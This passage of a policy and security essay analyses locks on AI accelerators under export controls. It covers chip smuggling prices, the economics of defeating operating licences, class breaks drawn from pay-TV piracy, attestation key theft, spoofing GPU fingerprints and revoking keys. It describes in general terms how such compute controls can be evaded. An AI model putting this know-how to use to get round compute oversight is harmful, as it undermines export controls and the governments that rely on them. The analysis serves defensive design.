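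*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a later and higher figure, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, that is about a million chips. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That may be true of Nvidia's sales but not of the effect on China, since by Epoch AI's median estimate smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power but a third of China's.

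The black-market price shows what buyers will pay for a chip that already works. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips could resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price in 2024 and 2025. At Ferreira's top price of $3.4 million per server, a B300 now costs $425,000, though that is an asking price and some buyers may pay less.

The same $425,000 would rent a B300 abroad around the clock for about four and a half years at November's rate. A Chinese company that could still rent abroad would have little reason to pay that much, unless it had to keep its data in China or expected to lose access.

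Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese business and that the black-market price had reached $2.8 million. Ten days later, a US rule that went much further took effect. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered companies. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says it wants to stop Chinese firms from using rentals to get round the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

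By 26 November the top reported price was $3.4 million. Two press reports cannot prove that the rule caused the increase, but prices should rise when a substitute disappears, though they could also fall back. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule. One Shenzhen vendor was also selling to Russians and Iranians, who may have even fewer alternatives than Chinese buyers.

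**Licensed sales.** In December 2025 the US government announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls it the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for sale there. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, thought these sales would ease China's shortage in the short term without slowing its effort to replace American chips. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its total because regulators had not cleared them. A legal H200 limits what a buyer will pay for an unlocked B300, but only if the seller can deliver it, and the buyer needs several H200s to do the work of one B300.

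**Chinese-made chips.** Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says Chinese developers can train models on domestic chips at extra cost, but the software is unreliable and export controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production expensive. ChinaTalk's figures imply that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 77% of the H100's computing power, and a B200 about 250%. On paper, a little over three 910Cs replace one B200. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would cost about $81,000, or $163,000 if poor software halved their useful output. If Huawei could fill every order on those terms, buyers would not pay $425,000 for a B300. Either Huawei can't supply enough chips or the drawbacks of using them are greater than this estimate assumes.

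### How locks raise the cap

The B300s on sale in Shenzhen run without an operating licence, so buyers currently pay a smuggler and don't need a laboratory to unlock them. If every new accelerator carried a lock, smuggled chips would arrive unusable. The buyer's cheapest alternative would then be an older unlocked chip, a rented one or a Chinese one, and the cap on what an unlocked chip is worth would rise to the cost of that alternative.

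Older chips without locks would limit the value of an unlocked chip for some years. Petrie and Aarne use Epoch AI's data to estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one appears. They allow another one to four years for manufacturers to build new security hardware into all the leading designs. Locked chips would therefore take roughly four to eight years to displace unlocked ones at the frontier. Less demanding users could rely on old chips for longer.

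After that, much of the premium that smugglers now earn would go to whoever could unlock the chips. Suppose an attacker buys locked B300s abroad for $80,000 each and could resell them, still locked, for the same price. The fixed cost, cost per device and yield are the same as in the earlier base case, and smuggling costs nothing.

| Price of an unlocked B300 | Margin per chip attempted | Chips to break even |
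|---|---|---|
| $117,000, its rental value | $8,600 | about 5,800 |
| $425,000, the top black-market price | $255,000 | about 200 |

Two hundred chips would fill 25 servers, which is a small order in this market. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Server listings with stock figures averaged around 1,200 GPUs each, though CNAS considers these figures patchy and probably unreliable.

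An attacker who sold thousands of unlocked chips would push the price down, so the figure in the second row could not last indefinitely. Even so, attackers have much more reason to break a lock when buyers have no other source. Allowing some rental under supervision, or licensing the sale of weaker chips, would reduce the reward for breaking it. But those concessions would also supply some of the computing power that export controls are meant to withhold, and a government has to weigh that loss against the cost of a stronger lock.

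### Prizes that do not depend on the number of chips

The calculation so far counts income per chip. That doesn't work for model weights, because a thief needs to extract them only once. The weights are worth roughly what it would cost to obtain an equally good model some other way.

The DeepSeek V3 training run described earlier took about 2.75 million chip-hours, which would have cost $7.7 million at the H100's rent in December 2025. That is well below the $50 million assumed for developing an attack, and DeepSeek published the weights, so nobody needs to steal them. But a secret model that needed a hundred times as much computing would cost about $770 million to reproduce, not counting salaries or failed experiments. Stealing it from a single chip would repay the fixed cost of the attack fifteen times over. Because this attacker needs only one chip, neither a large fleet nor a high cost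 per device would deter them.

States are a different exception, because they may value computing power above its market price. On the assumptions used for the B300, a buyer who paid $425,000 would need to earn about $36 an hour to recover the money, more than three times the November rent. Someone who pays that much either expects unusual profits or has a purpose other than profit. A government that wants a model for its armed forces, for example, may not care whether the chips ever pay for themselves.

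A cluster can be worth more or less than the sum of its chips. A developer who needs 16,000 accelerators for one training run and has 15,000 may pay a high price for the last thousand. Smuggled chips can be worth less in bulk. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a large smuggled cluster and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. Rental value is a reasonable guide to what a commercial reseller will spend on unlocking chips, but a state may spend far more.

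### What the defender can spend

A smartcard that costs about a dollar has almost no budget for protective parts, since even a tenth of its price is ten cents. Spending one per cent of the price on security would allow $300 for a $30,000 accelerator and $800 for an $80,000 B300.

Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guess, that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation required it and 20% if senior decision-makers strongly supported the scheme. For the B300, those increases would be $800 to $1,600, $4,000 and $16,000 respectively. The budget could be somewhat larger, since a data centre's cost also includes its buildings and power supply.

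We can compare the protection budget with the value of an unlocked chip by calculating how many dollars of attack cost each dollar of protection must create. The required attack cost is *yU* from the earlier formula, assuming a yield of 0.8 and a locked chip worth nothing.

| Device and budget | Value if broken | Attack cost needed | Needed per dollar of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank card, $0.10 | $1,000 | $800 | $8,000 |
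| $30,000 accelerator, 1% | $30,000 | $24,000 | $80 |
| B300 at rental value, 1% | $117,000 | $93,600 | $117 |
| B300 at rental value, 5% | $117,000 | $93,600 | $23 |
| B300 at black-market price, 1% | $425,000 | $340,000 | $425 |
| B300 at black-market price, 5% | $425,000 | $340,000 | $85 |

By this measure, the accelerators' larger budgets more than offset their larger value to an attacker, even at black-market prices. Each dollar spent on a bank card has to protect at least 19 times as much value as a dollar spent on any of the accelerators.

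Comparing security budgets per unit overstates accelerators' advantage in design, which a manufacturer pays for once and spreads over every unit. Ten cents on each of the 2.94 billion payment cards shipped in 2025 would come to $294 million, while $300 on each of the roughly 800,000 accelerators that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 would come to $240 million. Card makers can therefore afford a great deal of engineering, but they cannot afford to put a sensor, a battery or a second chip on every card. An extra few hundred dollars per accelerator would help pay for such parts.

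Defensive spending may be most effective when it reduces the share of chips an attacker can unlock without ruining them. An attacker who ruins a smartcard loses a dollar, but one who ruins a new B300 loses about $80,000. If the attack costs $5,000 per device and an unlocked chip resells for $117,000, the attacker loses money when more than about 27% of the chips fail. If the chip resells for $425,000, the attack stays profitable until 80% fail. A design that disables the chip when it detects interference could plausibly cause a 27% failure rate, but reaching 80% would require it to catch most attempts.

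Someone also has to be willing to pay for the security. According to *Tamper Resistance*, industry executives said none of their smartcard customers would pay for serious security until about 1995. An AI company might gladly pay to protect its own model weights, but it has no such reason to pay for a lock that restricts its own use of the chip, so a budget of 5% for operating licences would probably require a law.

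## Whether breaking one chip opens others

The break-even figures so far assume that an attacker has to open every accelerator separately. Pay-TV pirates didn't have to, because what they took from one card also worked in the others. Engineers call this a class break, an attack that, once found, opens every device of a type at almost no further cost. A class break would remove the protection that comes from laboratory time and the number of chips, so whether an attack can be reused often matters more than how hard the first break is.

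### What an attacker can reuse

An attacker may reuse a secret, a method or a flaw from one device to attack others, and the cost of attacking each further device depends on which of these they reuse.

| What the attacker reuses | Example | Cost per further device |
|---|---|---|
| A secret shared by the whole fleet | Pay-TV master key | A blank card, or nothing if software imitates the card |
| A secret shared by a batch | One key per production run | Nothing within the batch, a new break for the next batch |
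| One device's unique key, copied into imitations | Cloned bank card | Almost nothing per copy, but every copy has the same identity |
| Knowledge of the layout and method | The 2010 Infineon break | Six or seven hours in a laboratory, about $600 to $2,450 in machine time |
| A flaw in software or read-only memory | A leaked driver | A download |
| The authority's own signing key | The key that signs operating licences | Nothing |

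Giving each batch of accelerators its own secret may protect a fleet less than one would expect from the number of batches, because a company that orders 10,000 accelerators at once may receive most of them from the same batch. If a batch contains 10,000 accelerators and an attacker spends $100,000 to extract its secret, the attack costs $10 per chip in the batch.

Overlapping batches work better. Kuhn's lecture slides, *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, describe a pool of 300 keys in ten groups of 30, with each card holding one key from each group. If pirates open 20 cards, the share of cards that contain only stolen keys is (1 − (1 − 1/30)^20)^10, or about 0.08%, which is about 4,000 cards in a fleet of five million. The operator can still reach all the others with keys that the pirates lack.

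Reverse engineering a chip's layout has become cheaper. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson puts the price in China at 30 cents per gate, the basic unit of a logic circuit. A typical smartcard has 100,000 gates, so an attacker can buy a working simulation of one for $30,000. After that, the only cost of cloning another card of the same type is that of reading out its memory.

A flaw in software can be much cheaper to reuse. If the flaw is in read-only memory (ROM), which the manufacturer cannot rewrite, it remains for the life of the chip. Anderson describes two ways into a locked iPhone that the FBI wanted to open in 2016. His colleague Sergei Skorobogatov showed that a skilled person could remove the phone's memory chip and restore its contents after every few wrong guesses at the PIN. This method takes manual work on every phone. The other was Checkm8, a bug in the iPhone's ROM that was also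 present in other phones with the same ROM.

Unique keys don't help if someone steals the list of them. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, reported that the British intelligence agency GCHQ had hacked the card maker Gemalto's process for loading keys into SIMs. GCHQ obtained the keys to millions of SIMs without opening any. A chip can avoid this risk by generating its own private key and releasing only the public one, although Anderson notes that this slows production and requires a good source of random numbers on the chip.

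### How pay-TV pirates copied one break

A satellite broadcaster sends the same signal to everyone and receives nothing back. Anderson explains how operators of the 1990s tried to restrict such a signal to paying customers in *Copyright and DRM*, another chapter of his textbook. The operator scrambled the picture with a frequently changing key called a control word, and sent control messages along with the picture. The subscriber's smartcard combined those messages with a master key *K*:

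control word = MAC(*K*; message 1, message 2, message 3, message 4)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a calculation that nobody can reproduce without the key. The card passed the control word to the set-top box, which used it to unscramble the picture.

Every set-top box received the same scrambled picture, so every box needed the same control word. In VideoCrypt, the system on Sky's British satellite channels, all the cards on a channel gave identical replies, which Kuhn lists as a vulnerability. It was also hard to deal with subscribers individually, because the broadcast link typically carried only about ten control messages a second. Sending one message to each of five million subscribers would have taken nearly six days, so operators mostly sent messages to the cards they wanted to switch off.

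Some viewers exploited the identical replies without breaking a card. A subscriber recorded the control words for a programme and put them online, and other people used them to unscramble their own video recordings. VideoCrypt produced a 60-bit control word every 2.5 seconds, so the control words for an hour of television took up only about 11 kilobytes. Kuhn calls this sharing common practice. Anderson considers it a minor nuisance to the industry, since few viewers wanted to build or buy an adapter to connect a PC to their set-top box.

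A leak did more damage. Someone bought a second-hand PC and recovered an operator's complete subscriber-management system, including the master keys, from its disk. Enthusiasts then wrote software that imitated a subscriber's card perfectly, except that it ignored commands to deactivate.

Commercial pirates got their keys by opening genuine cards, and usually had clones on sale within months of a new card's release. The British pirate Chris Cary paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse engineer Sky's card. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a single break could let a pirate sell hundreds of thousands of clones. Spread over 100,000 clones, Cary's payment would come to about a dollar per card.

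The pirates sold cards to viewers across Europe, including those operators had no right to serve, and set up wherever it was legal. The industry lost a lawsuit against a pirate in Ireland, where selling forged cards was still legal, and Dublin became a centre for mail-order sales. By mid-1995 pirate cards were costing Sky 5% of its revenue, even though operators kept sending out electronic countermeasures and new cards.

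Kuhn concluded that pirates would reverse engineer any security chip within weeks if they expected to make a million dollars from it, and that the smartcards of the time were unsuitable for holding global secrets. Designers of governed accelerators can avoid global secrets more easily than broadcasters could, because an accelerator in a data centre can send messages back. An authority that signed one licence a day for each of ten million accelerators would need to make about 116 signatures a second, which a few ordinary servers could handle easily.

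### Why a broken bank card stays a small problem

Bank cards contain the same general kind of chip, but each has its own key, which gives access to only one account. Anderson says this is why bank cards and SIMs need only moderate physical protection, whereas pay-TV companies led innovation in secure chips and had theirs customised. Pay-TV cards were still cloned on a large scale, which suggests that sharing secrets between cards did more harm than weak silicon.

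The bank can also refuse a payment. When a shop's terminal goes online, the bank checks the card's code, the balance and any spending limit before it approves the sale. The code depends on a counter that rises with each transaction, so if a clone and the original are both in use, their counters soon conflict and the bank can block the card. A pay-TV operator could not make such checks because the pirate's set-top box never contacted it.

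With the $1,000 spending limit assumed earlier, invasive attacks on bank cards are a poor way to make money. If each card took as long as Tarnovsky's later chips, at the $350 an hour he paid, the thief would lose more than $1,000 per card. At Anderson's figure of $100 an hour, a 6.5-hour session costs $650 and leaves $350 per card. The thief would then need about 86 cards to recover the $30,000 spent on reverse engineering, and would have to steal each card and empty the account before its owner noticed.

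A dishonest terminal that extracted the key from every card it read would be a cheaper method. Anderson thinks banks could cope even with that, since criminals cloned magnetic-stripe cards in much the same way and banks learned to limit the damage. He expects systems to need much less protection than satellite TV does if at least one of the two devices occasionally goes online.

Each TPM also has a unique endorsement key, so extracting one TPM's keys exposes one machine. Infineon relied on this argument in 2010, and it holds as long as the attacker needs the machine in a laboratory. However, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points to TPM-Fail, an attack on the core of TPM attestation that requires no physical access. Unique keys still force such an attacker to target each machine separately, but repeating a software attack costs far less than repeating an invasive one.

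### Operating licences have no secret to steal

Chips that check operating licences need not share a secret, because each chip needs only a public key to check its licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a circuit that also stops owners from copying a licence to other chips. The circuit generates a random 128-bit number, sends it to the authority through the chip's owner, and accepts only a licence signed for that number.

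A valid licence adds to an allowance of computing operations. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up and falls by one with each operation. The circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls when the allowance is zero.

A licence copied to another chip fails because that chip has generated a different random number. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 10^−25. Unless attackers have a flaw to exploit, they therefore have to alter every chip. Petrie proposes making each alteration harder by scattering thousands of these circuits across the accelerator.

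Some of the threats Petrie considers would nevertheless be class breaks. A programmer might write software that does useful work using only the parts of the chip that no licence circuit controls, and that software would work on every accelerator of the same design. A weakness in the signature algorithm could let an attacker forge licences for the whole fleet.

Poor random numbers would let owners reuse old licences, and past problems with smartcards give some reason to worry about this. Anderson's group once tested a card that produced the same value every time they told it to generate a new key pair, and an attacker could exploit a fault like that without a focused ion beam.

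Petrie would combine several kinds of licence circuit in one chip so that a single weakness could not defeat them all. Some would use secret keys that the chip shares with the authority, in case quantum computers break the public-key algorithms. But the authority would then need a file of every chip's secrets, which would attract the same kind of thief as Gemalto's did. The public-key circuits would limit the damage, since the stolen file would not help to forge licences for them.

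Whoever steals the authority's signing key can license every chip for free. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together, storing the keys in dedicated security hardware, and using different keys for different batches of chips. With 100 equal batches, stealing one key would open 1% of the fleet. The authority can protect its keys more easily than the designer can protect the chip, because it can keep the keys in a guarded building, while the adversary owns the chip.

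### Attestation keys and who checks them

Attestation needs a secret on each chip, but different chips don't need to share the same secret. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), an Nvidia Hopper GPU creates its attestation key at startup and signs the matching public key with an identity key built into that GPU. The identity key is the more valuable of the two, since whoever has it could sign more attestation keys in that GPU's name.

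The Hacker News (2025) reported physical attacks on server enclaves (protected areas inside a computer's main processor) that extract attestation keys with cheap equipment. An attacker can then reuse the keys to make unprotected AI workloads appear protected.

How much an attacker can do with one stolen key depends on who checks the statements it signs. Sakurai points out that the manufacturer's certificate ties an attestation key to the identity number of the chip it came from, so every forged statement includes that number. A regulator with a register of accelerators would notice a thousand machines reporting the same identity, but a thousand customers who each checked one machine probably would not, unless they compared the numbers. One extraction could therefore deceive any number of separate customers until somebody discovers the theft, but it would hide only one accelerator from such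 a regulator.

Sakurai proposes that organisations with well-guarded data centres sign certificates for their machines' identity numbers. A customer would accept a machine's statement only if its number was on the organisation's list. In tests on Intel processors, the extra check took about five milliseconds. This would protect customers who trust the data centre, since an attacker could no longer pass off a machine at home as one of the organisation's.

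Sakurai's approach would not protect a regulator who suspects the data centre's owner, because it assumes that attackers cannot touch the organisation's own machines. For governed accelerators, the manufacturer or the regulator would have to keep the list, and the owner could still attack the listed chips.

Usage metering depends on the register in a similar way. A developer who wanted to hide a training run on 16,000 accelerators would have to falsify 16,000 reports, each with a different chip's key. But a flaw in the code that counts the work could let the developer falsify all of them at once.

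### Location checks and physical fingerprints

Someone who diverts an accelerator to a forbidden country must keep its key in a permitted one, where an ordinary server can use it to answer the location checks. If the register lists every chip separately, hiding 10,000 diverted accelerators requires extracting 10,000 keys, although one server could hold them all. At the $1,600 per chip assumed earlier for machine time and an operator, the extraction would cost $16 million, and the accelerators would have to still work afterwards.

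Unique keys don't make this unprofitable by themselves. $1,600 is only 2% of the price of an $80,000 B300, and the premium on China's black market has recently been many times larger. But unique keys do prevent the pay-TV outcome, in which one extracted key would have worked for every chip in the shipment.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same design, instead of by keys. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had used variations in the speed of a GPU's processing units to distinguish GPUs of the same model through a web browser, as a way to track people online. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes another approach based on timing, which needs no manufacturer's key and also checks network location.

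In Tee and Happel's method, the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they succeed differs between chips and serves as the fingerprint. The server sends a number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each waits, so every seed gives a different fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, the authority would record its fingerprints for many seeds. To check the chip later, it would send one of these seeds that it had not used in an earlier check, compare the answer with the record, and time the response.

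Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and two as the test.

| Test | GPUs correctly identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints, so an owner could not reuse an old answer for a new seed.

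These are good results for 24 chips, but a national register would contain far more. At an error rate of 1.2%, checking a million accelerators once would misidentify 12,000. Even the perfect score with two runs is statistically compatible with an error rate of 1.5%. Tee and Happel say the method still needs testing on more chips, over the chips' lifetimes, after transport and at different temperatures.

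Timing may be a more serious problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the calculation 1% faster, perhaps by running the chip above its normal speed, would save 29 milliseconds. That is enough time for a signal to travel through optical fibre to a chip 2,900 kilometres farther away and return. The method cannot locate chips precisely until the calculation is much shorter or nobody can speed it up.

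An attacker could also try to predict the fingerprints. Engineers have worked for years on physical unclonable functions, circuits that turn manufacturing variations into an identity or a key. Some are meant to answer a very large number of challenges, as Tee and Happel's method does. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, writes that attackers have used machine learning against this type and that nobody has yet shown it to be secure. Simpler versions that only generate a key have a better record and are already widely used commercially.

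An owner could run the fingerprint function many times before moving the accelerator and train a model on the results. If the model answered new seeds correctly and quickly enough, hiding each further chip would take some computing time but no laboratory work. Fingerprints might then be cheaper to defeat than keys. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different functions and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker who can imitate the known ones still risks failing the next check.

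The authority would also have to protect its file of recorded fingerprints. Writing about the Gemalto theft, Anderson argues that if the SIMs had used physical unclonable functions, the intruders would have taken the file of challenges and responses instead.

### One exposed chip can be enough to lose the weights

Model weights are a shared secret even if every accelerator has its own decryption key. All the chips that run a model need the same weights, just as all the set-top boxes tuned to a channel needed the same control word. If the model is too large for one chip, a thief needs every part of it but can get them all from the chips that run a single copy.

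Weights are easier to steal when more chips hold them, because the thief can choose the chip with the worst protection. Suppose each accelerator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being somewhere a thief could work on it undisturbed. If 10,000 accelerators each hold the full weights, the chance that at least one is exposed in this way is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. With 100 accelerators, it is about 10%. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by limiting where the weights go, but giving each chip a unique key does little to prevent this kind of theft.

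### How Nvidia's mining limiter failed

Nvidia has tried to restrict what buyers do with its chips, and the restriction failed without anyone opening a chip. In February 2021, it introduced a limiter on the GeForce RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, that halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers during a shortage. The card checked its drivers and firmware for Nvidia's signature, which was meant to stop miners from installing altered versions.

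The following month, Nvidia accidentally released a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the company could not undo the mistake because the cards accepted the driver's genuine signature, the driver had no expiry date, and people could keep redistributing it after Nvidia withdrew it. However, some checks still worked, and the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining companies mostly used Linux.

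An unrestricted card earned about $5 a day. If the limiter halved that, removing it was worth about $900 a year. That would not have paid for a laboratory session like Tarnovsky's, but the driver that removed the limiter was free.

Nvidia fixed the problem for new cards by requiring a newer driver with an updated limiter on those shipped from mid-May, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021). Owners of earlier cards could continue to use the leaked driver.

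Miners also found ways around the limiter itself, which had to recognise Ethereum mining from the card's activity. One program recovered up to 70% of the normal speed, and another used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on almost all the restricted cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti went from 77 million to between 108 and 110 million calculations a second. The software did not work on two models with a newer version of the limiter.

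The limiter lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped relying on mining. About a month later, a new Nvidia driver removed it, and PC Gamer confirmed the removal with its own test (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022).

An operating licence would avoid some of these weaknesses. It can block all computation, so it doesn't need to distinguish forbidden workloads from permitted ones, and a leaked licence soon expires. But a manufacturer could repeat Nvidia's accident by releasing signed firmware that skips the licence check. That would unlock every accelerator that accepted the firmware, without anyone stealing a key. The firmware licences that CNAS proposed as a first step would be especially vulnerable to this kind of mistake.

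The smartcard record is therefore most informative about accelerators that share a secret or have flawed code. Weight protection inherently involves a shared secret, and the code for any of the other functions could have a flaw. For an operating licence that uses a public key and sound code, the record suggests that a well-equipped laboratory could probably defeat the lock on one chip but would have to repeat the work on the next.

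## Revoking keys and replacing hardware after a break

An attacker who breaks a chip profits only while the break works. Revoking the compromised key or chip, so that verifiers or other devices stop accepting it, can shorten that time. Pay-TV operators used revocation against pirates for years, and when it stopped working they mailed every customer a new card. Accelerators could be easier to revoke than pay-TV cards because they can be made to request permission regularly, but replacing an accelerator costs thousands of times as much as replacing a card.

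### From a break to a refusal

Revocation takes four steps, any of which can fail. Somebody must notice the break, identify the key or model involved, and distribute a notice. Verifiers or other devices must then refuse the keys or models listed in it.

Pay-TV operators usually noticed breaks because pirates had to advertise, but a company that unlocks accelerators for its own use does not. An unlocked chip no longer needs to request licences, so missing requests are a clue, but chips that have failed or been retired also stop making them. In a fleet of ten million, an assumed failure rate of 5% a year would account for 500,000 such chips annually, and 10,000 unlocked ones would be hard to find among them.

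A copy is hard to identify when it carries the identity of a genuine device. Some pirates of the American satellite broadcaster DirecTV used PC software that imitated an authorised subscriber's card, according to Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*. Blocking that card's identity would also have cut off the subscriber.

The notice then has to reach everyone who might accept the key. A verifier that updates its list once a month may accept a stolen key for up to a month after the authority revokes it. If the notice has to pass through the attacker's device, the attacker can block it.

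An authority can easily refuse one key, but refusing a whole accelerator model may be too disruptive. If a million units are in use and attackers have unlocked 1,000 of them, refusing the model would stop 999 legitimate chips for each unlocked one. The authority would normally want to repair the legitimate chips first, and attackers would benefit from the delay.

### How DirecTV disabled pirate cards

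DirecTV could reprogram both its smartcards and its customers' receivers by satellite. It supplied its H cards with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999, and pirates learned to rewrite the cards to unlock every channel. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes the four-year contest that followed.

1. DirecTV broadcast a program that searched the H cards for pirate code and damaged the software on any card that had it.
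2. Pirates made their hacked cards read-only, so the program could no longer change them.
3. DirecTV sent a few bytes of new data to all H cards and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them. Pirates had to add the bytes by hand or make their cards writable again.
4. DirecTV repeated this until it had made 63 updates by November 2000. Pirates realised that the bytes were pieces of a program.
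5. On 21 January 2001, DirecTV used that program to write an endless loop into a part of the hacked cards' memory that can be written only once. The cards, which had once sold for several hundred dollars each, never worked again.

Most of this account comes from people in the piracy business. DirecTV confirmed only that it used electronic countermeasures from time to time. Next TV cites a website's estimate that the attack disabled 75 to 80% of hacked cards. The attack reportedly had no effect on pirates who used a PC to imitate a card, since they had no card for DirecTV to destroy. Hacked versions of the newer HU card were also already on sale.

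The third step worked because pirates still needed a receiver that DirecTV controlled. Operators whose cards held several keys could similarly switch to keys that the pirates had not extracted. Designers could build a comparable check into accelerators by making each chip exchange data only with neighbours whose security software is up to date. This would hinder an attacker who wanted to connect a few altered chips to a cluster of unaltered ones, but not an attacker who had altered every chip in the cluster.

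### Replacing a whole generation of cards

In spring 2002, DirecTV began mailing new cards to its more than ten million customers. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reports that the company planned to send out over 15 million cards in six months. Executive vice president Dave Baylor put the cost at "several tens of millions of dollars". Each card cost less than $10, but DirecTV also had to pay for postage, printing and customer support. Customers with several receivers had to put each card in the right one, so the company ran a dedicated channel with instructions.

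This was DirecTV's fourth generation of cards since 1994, and replacing the older ones took time. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, DirecTV issued H cards until October 2002, 21 months after it had disabled most of the hacked ones, and HU cards until April 2004.

Its competitor EchoStar, which ran the Dish Network service, replaced more than nine million cards and put the cost at $93 million, or about $10 per card. Two Next TV articles differ on the date: *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case* gives 2003, while *NDS, Dish Urged to Settle Up* gives 2004 and 2005. EchoStar blamed the piracy on NDS, which supplied DirecTV's card technology and had hired Christopher Tarnovsky, who later broke the Infineon chip. EchoStar sued for $94.6 million, and the judge awarded it $45.69, the price of a subscription, according to Courthouse News.

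EchoStar's pay-TV business, by then a separate company called DISH Network, finished another replacement in the second quarter of 2009. Converge Digest's *DISH Network Migrates its 14 million Subscribers to Nagravision Conditional Access* (2010) reported that the new security technology covered DISH's entire subscriber base. DISH told investors that it expected to need further replacements, and that its past security measures had sometimes worked only briefly or not at all.

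DirecTV did better with the card it introduced in the first half of 2004. *The State of TV Piracy In North America, Circa Q4, 2010*, a consultant's column published by Next TV, reported that the card was still unhacked in late 2010 and attributed Dish's problems to its choice of a cheaper, off-the-shelf card. The consultant's firm had an interest in that explanation because it advised pay-TV companies to buy better cards. Still, the two companies' experience suggests that the benefit of replacing hardware depends heavily on how well the new design resists attack.

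### How TPM and enclave makers revoke keys

Makers of TPMs and server enclaves can often revoke keys without replacing hardware. If an attacker extracts one chip's key, the manufacturer can add that key's certificate to a revocation list that verifiers download. If a flaw affects a whole model, the manufacturer releases an update with a higher version number.

Intel ties the keys of its SGX enclaves to that version number. Only an updated processor can obtain a new attestation key, so a verifier can distinguish it from one running the old version. Intel used this method in 2018 after researchers published Foreshadow, a software attack that could extract attestation keys. It released an update and issued new keys, and its verification service reported processors without the update as out of date. Each customer then decided whether to refuse them.

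A fault in Infineon's code for generating RSA keys, disclosed in 2017, required more work from users. Someone who knew only the public key could calculate the private one, although this took a lot of computing. Infineon corrected its TPM firmware, but that did not repair keys the TPMs had already generated, so owners had to create new ones. Estonia had the same problem with roughly 750,000 identity cards. It suspended their certificates and let people replace the keys over the internet, using a different algorithm that the cards already supported. Without that second algorithm, the government would probably have had to replace the cards.

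Updates help less against physical attacks, because an attacker who can extract the old key with laboratory equipment may be able to extract the new one the same way. Owners can also decline to update. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, in which a device stores a version number and refuses to run older firmware. This stops an owner from returning to a flawed version, but the stored number doesn't rise until the owner installs the update. For governed accelerators, the authority could solve this by refusing to license any chip that cannot prove it has the current firmware.

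### Which accelerator breaks revocation can stop

Revocation stops a break only if the attacker still needs someone else to accept the chip or its key.

| What the attacker has done | Who still has to accept the chip or key | Effect of revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted an unaltered chip | The licence authority | The chip stops when its licence runs out |
| Stolen an attestation key | Anyone who checks the chip's statements | Verifiers can refuse the key |
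| Installed old firmware that skips the licence check | Nobody, if the chip runs offline | None, unless other services or chips refuse it |
| Cut the licence check out of the circuit | Nobody | None |
| Copied a model's weights | Nobody | None |

A stolen attestation key is valuable only while people trust what it signs. An owner who uses one to lie to rental customers about a machine's security loses those customers once they refuse the key. But revocation would not affect a company that trains models on its own altered chips and doesn't connect them to anyone else's systems.

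Some altered chips could fall between these cases. For example, an attacker might disable a chip's licence check but still want to rent the chip to customers who require attestation. Revoking its attestation key would then make the chip less valuable, but the chip would still run. It would lose little value if the attacker could find other customers who did not require attestation.

### Why expiring licences work as revocation

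A licence lapses even on a disconnected chip, so the authority can revoke an unaltered chip by not renewing its licence. It doesn't have to find the chip or deliver a notice.

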